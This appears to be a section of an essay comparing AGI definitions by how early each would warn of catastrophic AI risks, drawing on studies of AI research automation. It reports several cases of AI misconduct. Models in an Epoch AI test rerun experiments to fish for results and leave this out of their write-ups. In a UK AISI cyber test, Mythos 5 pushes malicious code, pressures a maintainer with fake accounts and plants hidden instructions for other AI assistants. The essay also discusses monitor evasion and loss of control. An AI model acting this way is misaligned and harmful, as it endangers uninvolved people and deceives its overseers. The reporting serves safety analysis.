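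The table gives a rough judgment of when AI would meet each definition, compared with when it would first pose each danger.

| Danger | Labor substitution | Profit | Cognitive breadth | Research automation | Every task | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons misuse | after | after | after | after | after | Expertise in biology or chemistry is enough |
| Cyberattack | after | after | after | after | after | Skill with software is enough |
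| Loss of control | after | no fixed order | with or after | with | after | AI needs planning, deception and access, which an automated researcher would probably have |
| Runaway self-improvement | after | no fixed order | after | with | after | Only AI research has to speed up |
| Gradual loss of power | before or with | before | before | before | with or after | People lose power as they hand over work and decisions |

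None of these definitions would give warning of weapons misuse or cyberattacks, because a model that can design a pathogen doesn't have to be good at much else.

OpenAI's recent models reached dangerous levels in other areas before they could automate AI research, although one might expect the reverse, since a model that can do AI research is presumably good at science and software. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that the company treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, while none reached High for self-improvement, a level that is itself far short of full automation. In September, OpenAI designated Astra Critical for cyberattacks in the same week that it announced a research intern. These levels are partly precautions, so they don't prove that the models could cause a catastrophe. But if OpenAI had waited for automated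 research before preparing, it would have started too late by its own standards.

Defining AGI by research automation gives better warning of loss of control than defining it by the share of paid work AI can do. A system that does all of an AI company's research would write the code that trains its successors, and perhaps the code that monitors them, which would give it an opportunity to undermine human control. A system that does most of the world's paid work would also have opportunities, but it would probably come later.

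Automated research also doesn't have to lead to runaway self-improvement. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that the outcome depends on the returns to research. Once AI does the research, better software amounts to more researchers. If doubling the total research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, each round of improvement comes faster than the one before. If it less than doubles it, progress slows unless something else, such as more computing power, sustains it. Good's argument left open whether better machines would lead to an explosion, and no definition of AGI settles that question.

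An AI system could meet the profit test for AGI before or after most dangerous capabilities appear, because profit depends on the market as well as on what the system can do. OpenAI's models reached the levels the company classes as dangerous for weapons and cyberattacks years before it expected to make an annual profit.

### Replacing a few thousand researchers

A labor measure can miss the automation of AI research almost completely because so few people do that work. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, estimates that thousands of people now work to advance AI. If there were 10,000, all in the United States and each earning $1 million a year, and AI replaced all of them, the lost jobs would be a small share of US employment, and the lost pay, $10 billion a year, would be a small share of US wages.

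| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US workers replaced | 10,000 ÷ 170 million | about 0.006% |
| Share of US wages | $10 billion ÷ $12 trillion | about 0.08% |
| Share of AI researchers replaced | 10,000 ÷ 10,000 | 100% |

If all of these researchers lost their jobs on the same day and couldn't find others, the US unemployment rate would rise by about 0.006 percentage points. The government publishes that rate to one decimal place. Even if there were ten times as many, the rise would be too small to notice among the usual monthly fluctuations.

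Cotra expects that when AI contributes more to AI research than people do, the field will effectively have millions of researchers.

Weighting by wages makes the researchers count about 14 times as much as weighting by headcount, but that isn't nearly enough. A wage reflects what an employer has to pay for someone's work this year, not what happens to everyone else if that work leads to a machine that can do their jobs. Fixing the weights in a particular year solves the problem of falling prices but doesn't help here, since the researchers' share was tiny to begin with.

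### Definitions made for forecasting danger

Some researchers have avoided these problems by dropping the term AGI and defining what they are worried about. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The AI doesn't have to be general. Several narrow systems would count if their combined effect were large enough.

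A definition based on the size of AI's effect covers much of what people fear from AI, but it gives poor warning because people may not recognize an industrial revolution until they are well into it. It is more useful to forecasters, who can ask when such a change will happen without first deciding what kind of machine will cause it.

In 2021 Karnofsky proposed a more specific target, PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement"), meaning AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He hoped to avoid some of the confusion around AGI, and thought something narrower could be enough to change the course of history.

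PASTA would probably arrive before AI that can do most paid work, because it doesn't require AI to look after children or cut hair. But PASTA covers all of science, including experiments that need hands and laboratories. AI research is done almost entirely on computers, so AI might automate it first. If runaway self-improvement started there, PASTA would come as a result of it, too late to give warning.

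Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed a milestone that is much harder to weaken. AI systems are self-sufficient if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would have to run power plants, mine quartz, make chips and repair the robots that do this work. She thought AI might reach this milestone within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

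Self-sufficiency bears directly on human extinction, because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy themselves too. But they might take over the world while still relying on people for some physical work, perhaps paying or threatening them to do it. Cotra therefore warned in Planned Obsolescence against waiting for an obviously self-sufficient AI population before introducing safety measures. In the Asterisk interview *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she called self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone" and expected weaker milestones to be more directly useful to policymakers.

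Later in 2026 she described some earlier stages by asking how much a field would slow down if people left it. AI reaches *adequacy* when work could continue without humans, however slowly. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would slow the work more than removing all the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would speed the work up. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner can only make a computer play worse.

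As an example, suppose a laboratory makes 100 units of progress a year with people and AI working together:

| Stage | Progress without people | Progress without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 40 |
| Parity | 30 | 29 |
| Supremacy | 101 | 10 |

The losses don't have to add up to 100 percent because people and machines depend on each other. At parity in this example, removing either the people or the machines would reduce the laboratory's output by about 70 percent.

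Cotra applies the three stages to AI research and to the production of AI systems, including chips, factories and power plants. She expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years and wouldn't have been "totally shocked" to learn that it had already happened. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy another year after that. Production would come later because it requires so many physical skills.

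These milestones separate research from the rest of the economy, so they are better suited to warning of the runaway danger than a labor-substitution definition. But nobody can observe them directly. No company would send all its researchers home as a test, and Cotra points out that nobody would hand research over to AI when it was barely adequate. A company could run a smaller test by giving one project entirely to AI for a month, but that would miss some of what people contribute, such as deciding which projects to start.

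### How well AI does AI research

Two studies from October 2026 seem to conflict on how close AI is to automating its own development. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. On each of eight tasks, each model proposed experiments and the same separate AI agent carried them out, so a model couldn't get a high score just by writing better code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a powerful AI chip.

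Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about one-thirtieth as much.

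The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. On the same tests, the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. If these trends continue, the models would reach a warning threshold set at four times the current level in about six months if it is based on efficiency, and in more than two years if it is based on quality.

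*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a harder test by Epoch AI, which gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new method of training language models. Epoch AI compared their methods with one from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and that gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

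Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical experiments so that one might do well by luck. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model) but mentioned it only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left it out. A human researcher would have had to check everything, which reduces the benefit of automating the work.

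Jaffe and Sherburn gave models a clearly stated problem with quick feedback, while Epoch AI asked for an original idea and an honest account of whether it worked. The studies are compatible because AI can be better than experts at choosing the next experiment and still be unable to complete a research project. AI had not automated research under a definition that requires it to do all of a researcher's work.

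### Faster research without full automation

AI was already accelerating research, though. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week METR study at Anthropic. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

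Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling means that AI must be helping researchers a great deal. (She works at METR but had no part in the study.) Her reasoning goes as follows:

1. AI progress comes from both more computing power and better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
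2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power hasn't changed, two to three times the output requires the square of that in work, or about four to nine times as much.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. This might raise the figure to about ten.

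In other words, each researcher would do ten days' work in a day. Every step relies on assumptions that could be wrong, particularly that work and computing matter equally. But Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure, about twelve.

Self-improvement could therefore start to speed up well before AI can do research without people. In May, METR had criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A definition that requires full automation of research may give warning too late even for self-improvement, the danger it fits best. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" gives better warning because it measures the speed of progress and doesn't require full automation.

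Even so, people disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed it. Cotra thinks it has. Anthropic wrote in its public share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's evaluators agreed with the company in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

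The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check, so a company can have this kind of warning when no one else does. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that Anthropic's public models alone would fit a different explanation, that one model was unusually good and the general pace hadn't changed. The acceleration is clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

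### An attack during a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered dangerous model behavior on July 28, 2026, when it noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs a model took unauthorized action against real people and organizations on the internet, according to its *Incident Report*. Nine of the 10 runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which attempted the challenge 43 times, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

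Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. In the worst incident, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. It also left hidden instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off, as it usually did in such tests at the time.

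Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack by replaying the scenario offline. The researchers edited the model's running summary of its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test.

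After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the rules. But when it continued the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did better, but perhaps partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested.

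Mythos 5 attempted an attack that included social pressure and deception, although it met none of the five definitions. In the same month, AI was still failing at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. This modestly supports the table's judgment that AI could become hard to control before it can do most paid work. The support is only modest because an unsuccessful attack in a deliberately permissive test is far from a catastrophe.

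The experiment also points to a problem with every definition based on ability. Two models could have the same scores for reasoning, memory and mathematics, yet one might follow its instructions while the other attacked strangers. A written exam might not distinguish them either, since Mythos 5 could give the right answer about the attack and then carry it out. A warning system for loss of control has to include tests of what a model does when it is working on a difficult task and has a chance to break the rules.

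### When safety depends on limited ability

Anthropic said in its *Risk Report* (2026) that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. It based this on several claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that the company would probably reduce the harm from lesser misalignment.

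Three METR researchers examined the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, without the wider access METR later had for its study of research.

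If METR is right, the reassurance is temporary. Good safeguards might still work on a more capable model, but limited ability protects people only until that ability improves. Someone has to notice when that happens, and a general definition of AGI is too broad to help, because a model might become able to deceive its monitors while it still can't make a 3D model of a bathroom.

In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. AISI's *Technical primer* warns that if AI speeds up its own development, progress could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. A warning sign that takes six months to check would have been reasonable when models improved slowly, but it may be too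 slow by the time people need it.

### The case for labor measures

Labor measures still have some advantages as a warning. To replace a worker, AI has to finish whole projects, notice its own mistakes and keep going without help. It would need the same abilities to carry out a long plan that people were trying to prevent. If an AI gets each step of a 100-step plan right 95 percent of the time, it will complete the plan without an error only 0.6 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it will do so about 90 percent of the time. A sharp rise in the amount of work AI can do unsupervised is therefore a reason to worry about loss of control as well as about jobs.

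This argument works less well for cyberattacks, because an attacker can try again. AI can therefore be dangerous long before it is reliable enough to employ. With a 0.6 percent chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts would produce about six successes. That rate would be far too low for an accountant, but it might be enough for a hacker if the failures didn't alert the victims.

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett gave a different reason to pay attention to ordinary work. They argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating work across the whole economy, and that people overestimate how much research contributed to past growth. They also argued that a researcher's job takes a wider range of abilities than it may seem to, so by the time AI could do all of it, it could also do a large share of other jobs.

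If they are right about the range of abilities, AI would meet the labor-substitution and research-automation definitions at nearly the same time. A labor measure based on what AI can do would then give much better warning of runaway self-improvement than the table suggests. Epoch AI's October results offer some support for this view, because some of the models' failures were in judging and honestly reporting their own work, which matters in almost any job.

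The acceleration at Anthropic is evidence against Erdil and Barnett's argument. If METR's estimate is right, AI helped double the pace of progress there while it still couldn't do most freelance projects. Their argument is strongest against the idea that AI could completely replace researchers but no other workers. It is weaker against the possibility that partly automating research is enough to start a dangerous acceleration. Their main claim is also about economic value, which isn't a measure of danger, since an AI that designs pathogens might add very little to GDP.

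Labor measures are most useful for detecting a gradual loss of human power, which could happen even if every AI obeys its owner. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can take over these roles, the institutions have less reason to serve people. The changes also reinforce one another. For example, companies that rely on AI might use their wealth to win favorable laws, which would let them replace people faster.

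Taxes show how this might work. Suppose a country raises half its revenue from a tax on wages, and wages fall from 60 percent of national income to 20 percent while total income stays the same. The tax would bring in two-thirds less. To maintain its spending, the government would have to collect the difference elsewhere, most likely from the companies that own the AI, which would give it a strong reason to keep them happy. Tracking workers' share of income would reveal this shift, but an automated AI researcher could exist for years before the shift began.

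A labor measure has to count adoption to track this danger, since people don't lose power merely because a machine could do their jobs. Counting adoption isn't enough, though, because people can keep their jobs and lose the influence that came with them. A loan officer who approves whatever the AI recommends still counts as employed. Something similar may be happening in AI research. The Decoder reports Anthropic's June account that humans were responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, although the company still employed its researchers.
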